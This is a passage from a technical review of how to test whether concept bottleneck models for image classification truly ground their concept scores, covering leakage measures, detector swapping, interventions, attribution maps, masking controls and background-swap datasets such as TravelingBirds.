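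Parisini and colleagues report that both scores strongly predict how models behave under intervention, and do so better than earlier measures. Moreau and colleagues provide a small outside check. They trained four CBMs to classify news articles with pictures, then replaced predicted concepts with true values one at a time. The two models with CTLs of 0.38 and 0.39 gained almost no accuracy or lost some. An independently trained model with a CTL of 0.027 improved at first and then slipped slightly. Only the model with a CTL of 0.005 kept improving. It was trained with a penalty on CTL, which explains its low score, but the penalty involved no interventions. Leakage may not fully explain these results, since the two leakiest models also detected concepts least accurately.

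Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to weak concept supervision, incomplete concept lists, overly expressive concept representations and a label predictor of the wrong form. The news experiment supports the last cause. When Moreau and colleagues replaced the linear label predictor with one that could learn a curve for each concept, CTL fell from 0.208 to 0.145 and accuracy hardly changed. Training with a linear predictor seems to push the detector to encode information that the predictor can't compute itself.

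A low CTL is not evidence that the concepts are grounded. When all images of a species share the same concept labels, a detector can identify the species and output its labels. I(ĉ; y) then equals I(c; y), so the leakage score is zero.

### Exchanging detectors between models

If a detector and its label predictor have developed a private code, the detector's scores should be useless to another model's label predictor. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a test on this idea. They train several CBMs on the same concepts from different random starting points, then feed the scores of detector b to the label predictor of model a:

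h_{b→a}(x) = f_a(g_b(x))

The swap drop is the accuracy lost, and the retention is the share kept:

Δ_{b→a} = Acc_{a→a} − Acc_{b→a}

ρ_{b→a} = Acc_{b→a} / Acc_{a→a}

On CUB, with five jointly trained models and λ = 1, species accuracy averaged 70.7% for the original pairs and 70.2% for the 20 swapped pairs. The mean drop was 0.49 points, so the swapped pairs kept about 99% of the original accuracy. Individual swaps ranged from gains of nearly four points to losses of almost five, because one detector was weaker than the rest with every label predictor. Averaging over all the swaps removes this effect, since each detector appears equally often as the original and as the replacement.

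The second test used synthetic images that each showed one shape, with its form, colour, size and position varying between images. Ten yes-or-no concepts described the images, and the class depended on form and colour. The experimenters lowered λ to weaken the concept supervision.

| Training | λ | Accuracy, own detector | Accuracy, swapped detector | Agreement with concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
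| Joint | 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Joint | 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| Joint | 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| Reliability-aware | 0.1 | 100.0% | 50.5% | 62.3% |
| Reliability-aware | 0.01 | 100.0% | 29.5% | 52.9% |

At λ = 0.01, the swapped joint models did no better than the 20% expected from guessing among the five classes, even though each model was almost perfect with its own detector. The concept scores were also unreliable. Every image shows exactly four of the ten concepts, so answering "absent" every time would match 60% of the labels, more than the joint detectors matched at either lower setting of λ. Checking concept accuracy would have revealed this failure without swapping. Swapping adds most when concept accuracy is high and the exact values of the concept scores leak class information.

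The last two rows come from a training method that the same paper proposes. The method trains one detector with five label predictors at once, so a code that suits only one predictor does little to reduce the training loss. Each predictor receives the scores with a random fifth set to zero, because linear predictors trained on identical inputs would converge to the same weights. In a second phase, a penalty discourages the predictors from being sensitive to concepts that the detector gets wrong on validation images or on which separately trained detectors disagree. At λ = 0.1 the method roughly doubled swapped accuracy, and the first phase alone achieved most of the gain, reaching 48.6%. But agreement with the concept labels stayed close to that of answering "absent" for every concept, and simply raising λ to 1 solved the problem. On CUB the method lowered species accuracy by 1.5 points and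 did not reduce the swap drop.

A label predictor could also merely count the concepts present, regardless of which ones they are. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez check for this with two permutation tests on the annotated concept vectors. The first scrambles which concept goes to which of the predictor's inputs, so the value for "blue crown" might go to the input for "hooked bill". The second shuffles each concept's values among the images, which keeps every concept as common as before but breaks up the combinations. On CUB, both tests reduced the label predictors' accuracy from 98–100% to about 0.5%, the chance level for 200 species.

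The first result rules out a label predictor that only counts concepts, because scrambling the inputs leaves the count unchanged. The second result is less informative, because shuffling values among images removes every connection between an image's concepts and its class, which would reduce any predictor to chance accuracy. Both tests use the annotations instead of the detector's soft scores, so they cannot show whether the label predictor exploits small differences between those scores.

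A small drop after swapping detectors is weak evidence of grounding, because all the detectors learned from the same images and labels. In the paper's example, wings always appear against a blue background, and a detector may learn to use the background even when it trains on concept labels. Five detectors that all did this would be fully interchangeable, and so would five that identified the species and looked up its concepts. If confused species differ in 15 concepts, as assumed earlier, such a lookup would match about 96.1% of the concept labels, compared with 95.7% for the real detectors.

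A large drop is more informative because it means that two models use the same concept names for different signals. An evaluator could make a pass stronger evidence by training the detectors on different data, such as class-level labels for one and image-level labels for another, or photographs from different places. The detectors would then be less likely to share shortcuts, but a drop would be harder to interpret.

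Even when the average drop is small, the detectors can disagree about particular images. For one photograph of a Groove-billed Ani, a black bird, the five joint detectors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model misclassified the bird as a Shiny Cowbird, another all-dark species. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez measure such disagreement as the entropy of the average probability minus the average entropy of the individual detectors' probabilities. Across the test set, images with more disagreement about concepts also had much more disagreement about the species (a rank correlation of 0.93), and the models misclassified them more often. Training a few detectors and comparing their scores is therefore a practical way to find explanations that depend on random variation between training runs.

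### Correcting concept scores

Intervention was part of the original argument for CBMs, and it also serves as a test. If the label predictor uses the "blue crown" score as a measure of whether the bird has a blue crown, replacing a wrong score with the true value should usually improve the class prediction. If the score carries other information, the replacement removes it and accuracy may fall. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on its own concept predictions with its accuracy when every concept takes its true value. A drop in accuracy with the true values indicates that the model relies on information outside the concept values.

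The way an evaluator enters the correction affects accuracy, so a fall in accuracy after correction can reflect the edit as much as the model. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested a model that scores both the image and each class name on the same concepts. It picks the class with the best match, counting only the five concepts that contribute most. On CUB, the model was right 76.5% of the time. Moderately raising the score of every concept labelled as present increased accuracy to 83.2%. An increase four times as large reduced it to 71.7%, and replacing all the scores with yes-or-no labels reduced it to 58.6%. Shi and colleagues attribute the last result partly to labels that miss concepts and partly to the unfamiliar input.

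As a control, they also made the same number of increases per image but shuffled which concept received which increase, and accuracy on CUB fell to 53.5%. On ImageNet, the unshuffled edit raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1%, while the shuffled edit lowered it to 81.1%. The benefit therefore came from changing the right scores.

The edit's effect may not have come from the concepts' meaning, because concept labels can reveal the class. An object detector supplied the labels, and for each training image it searched only for concepts listed for that image's class. If Shi and colleagues labelled the test images the same way, the edit raised only concepts on the true class's list, which is a strong hint about the class. Shuffling removes both the hint and the meaning, so it cannot separate their effects. Full correction on CUB with class-level labels has the same problem.

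A good intervention result reveals little about a model's concept detector, as an experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga shows. He trained an ordinary bird classifier with no concept loss, but during training he overwrote 22 of its internal units with true concept values and penalised the resulting class errors. Correcting those units at test time then improved accuracy, as in a CBM. Without these corrections, the units ranked images by their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, compared with 93.9% for an independently trained CBM. Rising accuracy under intervention shows that the label predictor responds sensibly to values a person enters, but the model's own scores may still depend on something other than the named concepts.

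### Keeping or deleting concept scores

A CBM's explanation usually lists the few concepts that contributed most to the prediction. To test whether the prediction depended on these concepts, Shi and colleagues ranked the concepts for each image by their contribution to the class score. They either kept the top k and removed the rest, or removed the top k and kept the rest. As a control, they did the same with k concepts chosen at random from those that had contributed positively. The table gives species accuracy on CUB, where the intact model scored 76.5%.

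| k | Keep top k | Keep k random | Delete top k | Delete k random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 19.2% | 43.2% | 58.8% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 38.9% | 20.9% | 41.2% |
| 3 | 72.6% | 57.2% | 7.6% | 27.2% |
| 5 | 76.5% | 75.0% | 2.0% | 8.5% |

Comparing against randomly chosen concepts is a demanding control, because only about ten concepts contribute to a typical prediction and a random choice often includes important ones. The top concepts still mattered more at every k. The result for keeping five concepts is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model uses only five concepts for each class.

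These results support only the conclusion that the class prediction used the numbers in the explanation, not that those numbers measure the concepts they are named after. Leakage can even improve the results. If the "blue crown" score encodes the bird's species, the label predictor will rely on it heavily, and deleting it will greatly harm the prediction.

None of the tests so far alters the photograph, so a detector that computes "blue crown" from the wings passes them whenever the wings predict the crown color in the test images. CTL and ICL compare scores with labels, while the permutation, intervention and deletion tests change the input to the label predictor. Swapping replaces the detector, but with another trained on the same data.

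### Whether leakage can be harmless

The leakage scores treat all surplus information as a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga, who disputes this, states two formal conditions for benign leakage. Let r be the part of the representation that interventions leave alone. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

so r must contain everything in the image that bears on the class and that the concepts miss. The second, localisation, is

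I(y; ĉᵢ | r, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ)

where −i stands for all concepts except i. The score that a user can change must add as much about the class as the true concept does, given everything else.

He also offers evidence that a leaky model can use its concepts much as a clean one does. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in his 22-concept bird model, which has 500 extra units, with those in an independently trained CBM. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, close to the 4.45 for two independently trained CBMs with different random seeds. Without the training term that penalises errors after full correction, only 2.01 matched. However, the comparison covers only the largest weights, and 500 smaller ones can still determine the prediction in many cases.

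*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026) proves that correcting a set of concepts S can do arbitrarily large harm, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The harm is defined as η(S) = R_S − R_∅, the average class loss after the correction minus the loss before it.

Suppose, for example, that a bird is a jay exactly when its crown is blue, the displayed crown score is wrong for one image in ten, and a hidden unit switches on for exactly those images. A label predictor that reverses the score whenever the hidden unit is on will always be right. When a user corrects a wrong score, the hidden unit stays on, so the predictor reverses the corrected score and misclassifies the bird. Correcting every wrong score therefore lowers accuracy from 100% to 90%.

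Users will also typically correct only a few of a model's concepts, which may number in the hundreds, so harm from partial correction matters as much as harm from full correction. Verghese and colleagues trained bird models with extra unlabelled units on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. In the models with no special training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss by 0.0198 on average. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, it lowered the loss by 0.0019 on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss at some point exceeded its value before any correction.

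Their remedy is a second training term, which samples a set of corrected concepts S and one more concept i and penalises any increase in loss from correcting it:

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S)

Adding this term cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%. Concept error was lower than with Espinosa Zarlenga's term alone but slightly higher than with neither term.

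The share of harmful orders overstates the problem because it counts any increase in loss, however small. The worst increase averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the harm that full correction did in the models without special training. The orders were also random, whereas a person would probably start with scores that look wrong. Still, the finding means that an evaluator testing a leaky model should report separate results for one, two or five corrections, as well as accuracy after all corrections. Harm also grew as the concept set explained less of the class, so corrections need the closest checking in models that depend most on leakage.

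CTL is of little help with models of this kind because it examines the displayed scores one by one. In a model with 500 extra units, those scores can be clean while the extra units carry the rest of the information about the class. The evaluator has to look for such a bypass in the model's design and measure accuracy while holding the bypass constant. On CUB, comparing a model's accuracy with that of a probe on its displayed scores serves a similar purpose.

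## Finding and removing the image evidence behind a concept score

An evaluator has to examine the photograph to find out whether a "blue crown" score comes from the bird's crown. Attribution maps can suggest where the evidence lies, and masking part of the image can test whether the score depends on that part. Both methods require the crown's location, which CUB provides.

### Attribution maps on birds

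Margeloiu and colleagues made attribution maps for jointly and independently trained bird models. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, gradually turns a baseline image b, in this case random noise, into the photograph x. Along the way it adds up how strongly the concept score g responds to each pixel i:

contributionᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂g(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

The contributions of all the pixels add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's.

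For "wing pattern", the contributions covered the whole bird in both models. For "leg color", none fell on the leg, and two other attribution methods gave the same result. Other maps, all from training photographs for which both models predicted the concept correctly, also concentrated outside the named part.

A handful of pictures cannot show how common the problem is. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the same observation into a number, the Concept Trustworthiness Score (CTS):

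1. Crop each photograph to the bird and resize it, so that all the birds are about the same size.
2. Compute an attribution map for the concept.
3. Centre a window of 90 × 90 pixels on the map's highest point.
4. Count a hit if the annotated part lies inside the window.
5. Average the hits over all images that have the concept, then over all concepts.

For ordinary CBMs, the maps came from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM works on the network's last grid of features instead of on pixels. It weights each feature by how strongly the concept score responds to it, then adds up the weighted features at each grid position. It keeps only the positive sums and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image.

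CBMs of the original design had a CTS between 11.7% and 26.2%, depending on which of eight image networks they used. The network with the highest species accuracy, 81.5%, had the lowest CTS. If the cropped images were 224 pixels wide, a common size, the window covered 16% of the image. A random peak would then hit any part away from the edges about 16% of the time, and three of the eight networks scored lower.

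### Why a map is only an estimate

Grad-CAM relies on each position on the feature grid describing the same position in the photograph, which Huang and colleagues point out deep networks do not guarantee. By the last layer, the features at the crown's position may contain information from the wings or the background. The map can then highlight the crown when the evidence came from elsewhere, or miss the crown when the score depends on it. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing attribution methods might be poorly suited to concept bottleneck models.

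CTS also uses only the map's highest point. A map spread over the whole bird counts as a hit if its peak falls near the crown, and a window centred on the bill may also include the crown. The energy pointing game instead measures how much of the whole map lies on the part.

A model's CTS depends heavily on the experimental set-up. Huang and colleagues designed a CBM that compares patches of the image with learned examples of bird parts, and in their tests its CTS was about 40 points higher than ordinary CBMs scored. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) retested this model on CUB with a different image network and uncropped photographs. The model scored 27.6%, compared with 53.1% for a jointly trained CBM. CTS values from different papers are therefore not comparable, and even the ranking of two designs can reverse.

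Some designs make the map part of the model instead of estimating it afterwards. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that computes a map for each concept and uses it in the prediction. On RIVAL-10, a collection of photographs with outlined attributes, the model's maps overlapped the outlines by 16.2%, slightly less than the 17.1% for Grad-CAM maps of a competing CBM, although a larger share of the highlighted area lay inside the outlines. In Yan and colleagues' tests on CUB, the model had a CTS of only 24.3%. A built-in map shows which grid positions the model used, but those positions can still contain information from the rest of the image.

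### Masks and three measures of locality

Masking avoids these assumptions by changing the model's input. In one photograph from Huang and colleagues, the map for "grey forehead" centred on the bird's underparts. Removing the whole head lowered the model's predicted probability of a grey forehead only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses maps and masks together because a map explains a prediction after the fact, while masking a region shows whether the prediction needs it. The masking test sets every pixel in the box around a concept to zero and measures how much of the concept's score remains. Saralajew and colleagues report that CBMs trained without human concept labels kept 87–90% of their scores in this test.

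*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) defines the idea formally. The local region Lⱼ(x) is the smallest set of pixels in image x that is enough to determine concept j. A detector respects locality if changes outside that region do not change its score for concept j. The paper measures this in three ways, each averaged over the k concepts.

Locality leakage is the largest change in the score that anyone can produce by altering pixels outside the local region:

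(1/k) Σⱼ max |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|, over all images x′ that match x inside Lⱼ(x)

Despite its name, it does not measure class information in the concept scores.

Locality intervention uses the same expression, but x′ must be a real image from the dataset with the same true value for concept j. A user does not correct any scores. Its value is a maximum, so a single misread image can raise it sharply.

Locality masking compares two averages. Let M(x, j) be image x with concept j's region covered, and let Sⱼ be the set of concepts whose regions do not overlap concept j's.

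relevant masking = (1/k) Σⱼ |g(M(x, j))ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|

irrelevant masking = (1/k) Σⱼ (1/|Sⱼ|) Σ_{j′∈Sⱼ} |g(M(x, j′))ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|

A detector that respects locality has a high value for relevant masking and a low one for irrelevant masking.

Raman and colleagues began with artificial images containing one to eight shapes, each a triangle or a square. The shapes varied independently, so the rest of the image could not help to identify any given shape. Every model learned the task perfectly, yet locality leakage was at least 0.4 in all of them and above 0.9 in networks with seven layers. None of the remedies tested (stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on adversarial examples) solved the problem without reducing accuracy.

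These worst-case changes may reveal little about how a model responds to ordinary images. One seven-layer CBM had the maximum locality leakage of 1.0, but in masking tests, covering a shape changed the scores for that shape by 0.500 on average, while covering a different shape changed them by only 0.052. A CEM had lower leakage (0.724), but its scores changed almost as much when the mask covered the wrong shape (0.355) as when it covered the right one (0.380). Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs partly because of their lower leakage, but the masking results favour the ordinary CBM.

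They also masked real photographs from CUB and COCO. COCO contains everyday scenes, and its concepts are objects such as bowls. On CUB, the mask was a black disc around the part's centre, trimmed to avoid covering neighbouring parts. The table gives the average change in concept scores. ProbCBM is a CBM variant that represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors.

| Photographs | Model | Relevant region masked | Irrelevant region masked |
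|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Ordinary CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, masking the named part had almost the same effect as masking another part. Filling the masks with average colours instead of black gave similar results. In a separate test on tails, even large masks barely changed the model's confident predictions.

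The CEM and ProbCBM figures are changes in concept scores, although Saralajew and colleagues describe them as changes in concept accuracy of at most 3.5 points. A score can fall from 0.95 to 0.85 without changing the model's answer. The averages also include concepts that are absent from the image. Covering a blue crown should not affect a "yellow crown" score that is already near zero, so even a well-grounded detector would have a relevant masking value far below 1. The gap between the two columns is therefore more informative than the values in either column.

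### When concepts predict one another

A detector can do well without the named part if other concepts predict it. Raman and colleagues prove a bound on how well this can work. Suppose that a detector already predicts some concepts perfectly, and that s rules connect them to another concept j. A rule might be "if the back is blue, the crown is blue". Each rule applies to at least a share β of images and is right at least a share 1 − α of the time when it applies. Then there is a way to predict concept j from the known concepts alone with an error of at most

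ε ≤ α + (1 − β)ˢ

The proof constructs such a predictor, which goes through the rules in order, uses the first one that applies, and guesses "absent" if none does. In the bound, α covers the rules' mistakes, and (1 − β)ˢ covers images to which no rule applies. With ten rules that each apply to 30% of images and are right 95% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.078. A detector could then be right about blue crowns 92% of the time without using the crown.

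The theorem omits a necessary condition, that the rules apply independently. Its proof multiplies the probabilities that successive rules fail to apply, which is correct only under that condition. If blue backs and blue wings always occur together, a rule about wings covers no images that the rule about backs missed. The theorem also proves only that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it.

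The theorem suggests that more varied training data should help, and Raman and colleagues tested this by training on only some of the concept combinations in each dataset. Locality intervention fell as they added combinations. With half of the combinations, it was 0.06 for images with eight shapes and 0.14 for CUB and COCO. On CUB, however, this is weak evidence of grounding, because a detector that always recognised the species and looked up its class-level labels would have a locality intervention of zero. It would give the same "blue crown" score to every bird with that label.

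The playing-card experiment by Furby and colleagues is cleaner evidence that varied combinations of concepts help. They also looked for the effect in CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, using 13 findings such as "fracture" as concepts. Findings vary from image to image in the original data, but in each of three modified versions, all images with findings had the same set of three, four or five.

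The attribution maps for models trained on the original data differed between findings. For models trained on the modified versions, the maps highlighted much the same area for every finding. But even with varied findings, the maps rarely localised them accurately. On average, less than 40% of the positive contribution to any finding's score came from the area that radiologists had outlined. The training labels may partly explain this, because software had extracted them from written reports and the experimenters counted uncertain findings as present.

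For some findings, including "lung opacity", the models trained on fixed combinations had more of their positive contribution inside the outline. Furby and colleagues explain that a model using one area for every concept will appear well grounded for whichever concept belongs in that area. An evaluator can detect this by comparing the maps for several concepts on the same image. The X-ray experiment does not isolate the effect of varied combinations, because the modified datasets were also much smaller, with 636 to 44,974 images, and the models trained on them predicted concepts less accurately.

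### Comparing a mask with matched controls

A black patch looks unlike anything in the training photographs, so masking part of an image with one may disturb features throughout the network and lower any concept score. A drop in the "blue crown" score after masking the crown is therefore hard to interpret without a comparable edit elsewhere in the image. A mask can also leave evidence behind, for example, when its outline reveals the length of a tail.

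In their audit of CUB, Saralajew and colleagues used random areas and unrelated body parts as controls. Raman and colleagues' irrelevant masks also serve as controls, but they may differ in size from the relevant mask. Their measures also treat a mask that raises a score the same as one that lowers it. Filling the removed area with realistic background makes the edited image less strange, but a control is still needed to measure the effect of editing.

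Yan and colleagues trained the Evidence-Aligned Concept Bottleneck Model (EA-CBM) with matched controls. The target edit replaces the part named by the concept with a mixture of blurred image, average colours and noise. Control edits do the same to other parts of the same object. The control regions are either annotated parts of similar area or shifted copies of the target mask, and they never overlap the target.

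Let z be the concept's logit. The signed changes are

Δ_tar = z(target edited) − z(original)

Δ_ctrl = z(control edited) − z(original)

A negative value means that the edit lowered the score. The training loss combines three averages over images and controls:

L_pert = mean ρ(Δ_ctrl − Δ_tar) + ½ mean ρ(−Δ_tar) + ½ mean ψ(Δ_ctrl)

The function ρ(u) = ln(1 + e^(0.25 − u)) is large when u is negative and approaches zero as u grows. The first average therefore penalises a model unless removing the part lowers the score more than the control edit does. The second penalises it unless removing the part lowers the score. In the third, ψ(t) penalises any change the control edit causes, up or down. In its usual form, ψ(t) equals t²/2 for changes smaller than 1 and |t| − ½ for larger ones.

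The following example uses invented logits for three models that all score "blue crown" at 2.0 on the original photograph. The control edit covers a patch of wing the size of the crown.

| Invented model | Logit, crown removed | Logit, wing patch removed | Δ_tar | Δ_ctrl | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the crown | −1.0 | 1.8 | −3.0 | −0.2 | 0.12 |
| Disturbed by any patch | 0.5 | 0.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 | 1.35 |
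| Relies on the wing | 1.9 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −2.5 | 4.10 |

Removing the crown lowers the middle model's probability of a blue crown from 88% to 62%, but removing the wing patch, which serves as the control, lowers it by nearly as much. Without the control, the model would appear to use the crown. The model's loss is the sum of 0.77 for the small difference between the edits, 0.13 for the target and 0.45 for the control.

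### What EA-CBM gains from region annotations

EA-CBM also has two training objectives that use the annotated regions directly. One, called matching, trains the features inside a concept's annotated region to resemble that concept's learned filter more than other concepts' filters. The other, called grounding, raises the concept's evidence inside the region and suppresses it outside. The model computes evidence at each position on a 16 × 16 grid and averages it to obtain the concept's logit. The model needs the annotations only during training.

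Yan and colleagues compared EA-CBM with twelve other CBMs on six datasets with region annotations. On most of these datasets, they used a looser version of CTS that counted a hit if the window touched the region at all. For CUB, the window still had to contain the part's location. The table gives CTS in per cent. In the 5% runs, 5% of the training images had concept labels and region masks, and the rest had only class labels.

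| Dataset | Best other CBM | EA-CBM without region objectives | EA-CBM, 5% annotated | EA-CBM, fully annotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS (object parts) | 56.0 | 39.9 | 68.8 | 83.2 |
| Pascal-Part (object parts) | 59.5 | 35.6 | 80.9 | 89.7 |
| MonuMAI (architecture) | 64.5 | 49.2 | 67.9 | 91.0 |
| FunnyBirds (rendered birds) | 88.2 | 33.2 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| CUB | 56.2 | 17.8 | 85.5 | 98.4 |
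| CelebA (faces) | 91.3 | 64.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

With full annotation, EA-CBM beat the best other model by 8.6 to 42.2 points. With 5% annotation (200 images on CUB and 53 on MonuMAI), it still led by 3.4 to 29.3 points, and its class accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the fully annotated model's. A CBM can therefore learn where to place its evidence from few annotated images, at least as CTS measures it.

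But EA-CBM trained on the locations that CTS checks, and most of its competitors did not. The maps used for CTS are also the positive part of the evidence that the matching and grounding objectives adjust during training. A high CTS on new photographs shows that the model has learned to place its evidence at the annotated part, but it isn't enough to show that the evidence depends on the pixels there, because each grid position in EA-CBM's image network can use information from the whole photograph.

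Yan and colleagues tested that dependence by removing regions from test images. They filled the target region with a flat average colour and compared the result with up to two controls, which were shifted masks of nearly the same area on the same object. They counted how often removing the target lowered the logit more than removing the controls did on average. If the target mattered no more than the controls, this would happen about half the time. The table gives the results for CUB with different training objectives.

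| Region objectives in training | CTS | Target removal lowered the score more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| Matching | 96.5% | 67.4% |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2% | 66.6% |
| Matched edits (L_pert) | 23.5% | 95.2% |
| All three | 98.4% | 96.1% |

On CUB, matching and grounding raised CTS by 80 points but barely changed how often the score responded to removal of the named part. Training on matched edits raised that response rate but barely changed CTS. The position of the map's peak is therefore nearly useless on CUB as a measure of whether the score depends on that part of the photograph. The two measures were more closely related elsewhere. On CelebA, matching alone raised the response rate from 76.1% to 91.2%.

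The removal test is better evidence than CTS, but it still favours EA-CBM. The model was trained on partly erased images, with shifted masks among the controls, and its loss rewards almost exactly what the test counts. The test erased with a flat colour not used in training, but it made the same comparison. It also counts a tiny difference the same as a large one. Removing the target lowered the fully trained model's logits by an average of 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, so in the weakest case the named part had little effect. An independent test would use a kind of edit that was not used in training.

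It would also have to change the attribute and leave the part in place. Removing a crown can show that a "blue crown" score depends on that region, but not that it depends on the colour blue. This hardly matters for a concept such as "leg" in Pascal-Part, where the part itself is the concept, but it matters a great deal on CUB. The three region objectives together raised CTS there from 17.8% to 98.4%, but mean average precision, which measures how well the concept scores rank images with an attribute above those without it, fell from 32.8% to 32.0%. Noisy attribute labels may hide some improvement, but placing the model's evidence on the crown far more reliably did not measurably improve its recognition of the crown's colour.

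## Breaking correlations with swapped backgrounds and rendered scenes

Suppose every blue-crowned bird in a test set has barred wings and no other bird does. A detector that responds to the blue crown and one that responds to the barred wings will then give the same answer on every image, so their accuracy on that set will be identical. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs images of birds with only one of the two features.

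### Four kinds of image

Crossing the concept with the cue gives four kinds of image.

| | Barred wings | Plain wings |
|---|---|---|
| Blue crown | Both detectors answer "yes" | Crown detector "yes", wing detector "no" |
| Crown of another colour | Crown detector "no", wing detector "yes" | Both detectors answer "no" |

A detector that responds to crowns and one that responds to a correlated feature produce different outputs only for birds with exactly one of the two features, and ordinary photographs may include very few of these birds. If each feature occurs in half of the images and the correlation between them is r, such birds make up (1 − r)/2 of the images. At r = 0.88 that is 6%, so a crown detector that relied only on the other feature would still be 94% accurate.

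Accuracy on birds with blue crowns and plain wings should also be reported separately from accuracy on birds with other crowns and barred wings, because an average would hide which group the detector gets wrong. A detector that outputs "yes" only when both features are present fails on every blue-crowned bird with plain wings and is right about all the others. A detector that outputs "yes" when either feature is present fails only on birds with barred wings and no blue crown.

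Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, applied this logic to existing photographs. For each pair of concepts, they split the test set into dependent samples, which have both concepts or neither, and independent samples, which have exactly one. On CUB, accuracy for strongly correlated pairs such as "blue forehead" and "blue crown" was lower on the independent samples, while accuracy for concepts that rarely occur together was lower on the dependent samples.

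The method takes almost no extra work, but it needs independent samples. In a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 concepts, only 18 of the 903 concept pairs had enough images of each kind. The method also considers one cue at a time. For the digits 1 and 2 on the signs, whose correlation was 0.64, the "2" score was less accurate on independent samples, which suggested a problem with that score. But when the researchers edited example images, erasing the 1 barely changed either score, while erasing the 2 changed both. They suspect that the scores also depended on features other than the two digits.

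On CUB with class-level labels, the split also fails to expose a detector that looks up concepts by species, because such a detector still predicts the concepts correctly on independent samples whenever it identifies the species correctly.

### The same birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues created the missing combinations for one cue, the background. For their TravelingBirds dataset, they used CUB's outlines to cut each bird from its photograph, then pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of location. They randomly assigned each species its own type of scene in the training set, so Black-billed Cuckoos always appeared on forest paths. They shuffled these assignments for the test set, which placed the cuckoos in coffee shops.

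The table compares the resulting errors with those on ordinary CUB photographs.

| Model | Species error, CUB | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, CUB | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

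This is evidence in favour of CBMs. All three CBMs, even the jointly trained one, had been less accurate than the ordinary classifier on CUB but beat it by 13 to 15 points once the backgrounds changed. That gap is many times larger than the variation between training runs.

Koh and colleagues attribute this to species sharing concepts. Each of the 112 concepts belongs to at least ten species, so a blue crown appears against at least ten types of scene in training. A model could still use the shortcut in principle, because the scene identifies the species and the species determines every concept label. But an ordinary classifier has to learn only one scene per species, while a "blue crown" detector would have to learn an arbitrary list of scenes, which is probably harder than learning the crown itself.

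The bottleneck reduced the dependence on backgrounds but did not remove it. Concept error roughly doubled, although the pasting itself may have caused part of the increase, since the CUB figures are for models trained and tested on intact photographs. A test set with birds pasted onto their training backgrounds would separate the effect of pasting from the effect of changing the background. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) later reported a species error of 41.6% and a concept error of 5.5% on TravelingBirds for a design that models how concepts and classes depend on one another.

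The experiment doesn't test cues on the bird itself, because each cut-out moves in one piece. A Blue Jay's crown, wings and necklace stay together on every background, so the experiment adds no blue crowns with plain wings. A detector that identified the species and looked up its concepts would also be fairly robust to new backgrounds. If confused species differ in 15 concepts, as assumed earlier, such a lookup with the joint model's 48.2% species error would have a concept error of about 6.5%, close to the actual 6.9%. The match is only rough, because background changes may lead to confusion between less similar species, which would raise the lookup's error. Still, the concept errors give little reason to rule out a lookup.

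Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and expect robustness to depend on the choice of concepts. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) supports that expectation with a simpler task, telling waterbirds from landbirds when a water or land background predicts the answer during training. Two kinds of CBM relied on background concepts when their concept lists included them. Retraining with only bird concepts raised performance on the hardest combinations of bird and background by 0.064 to 0.133, while retraining with only background concepts lowered it by 0.075 to 0.117.

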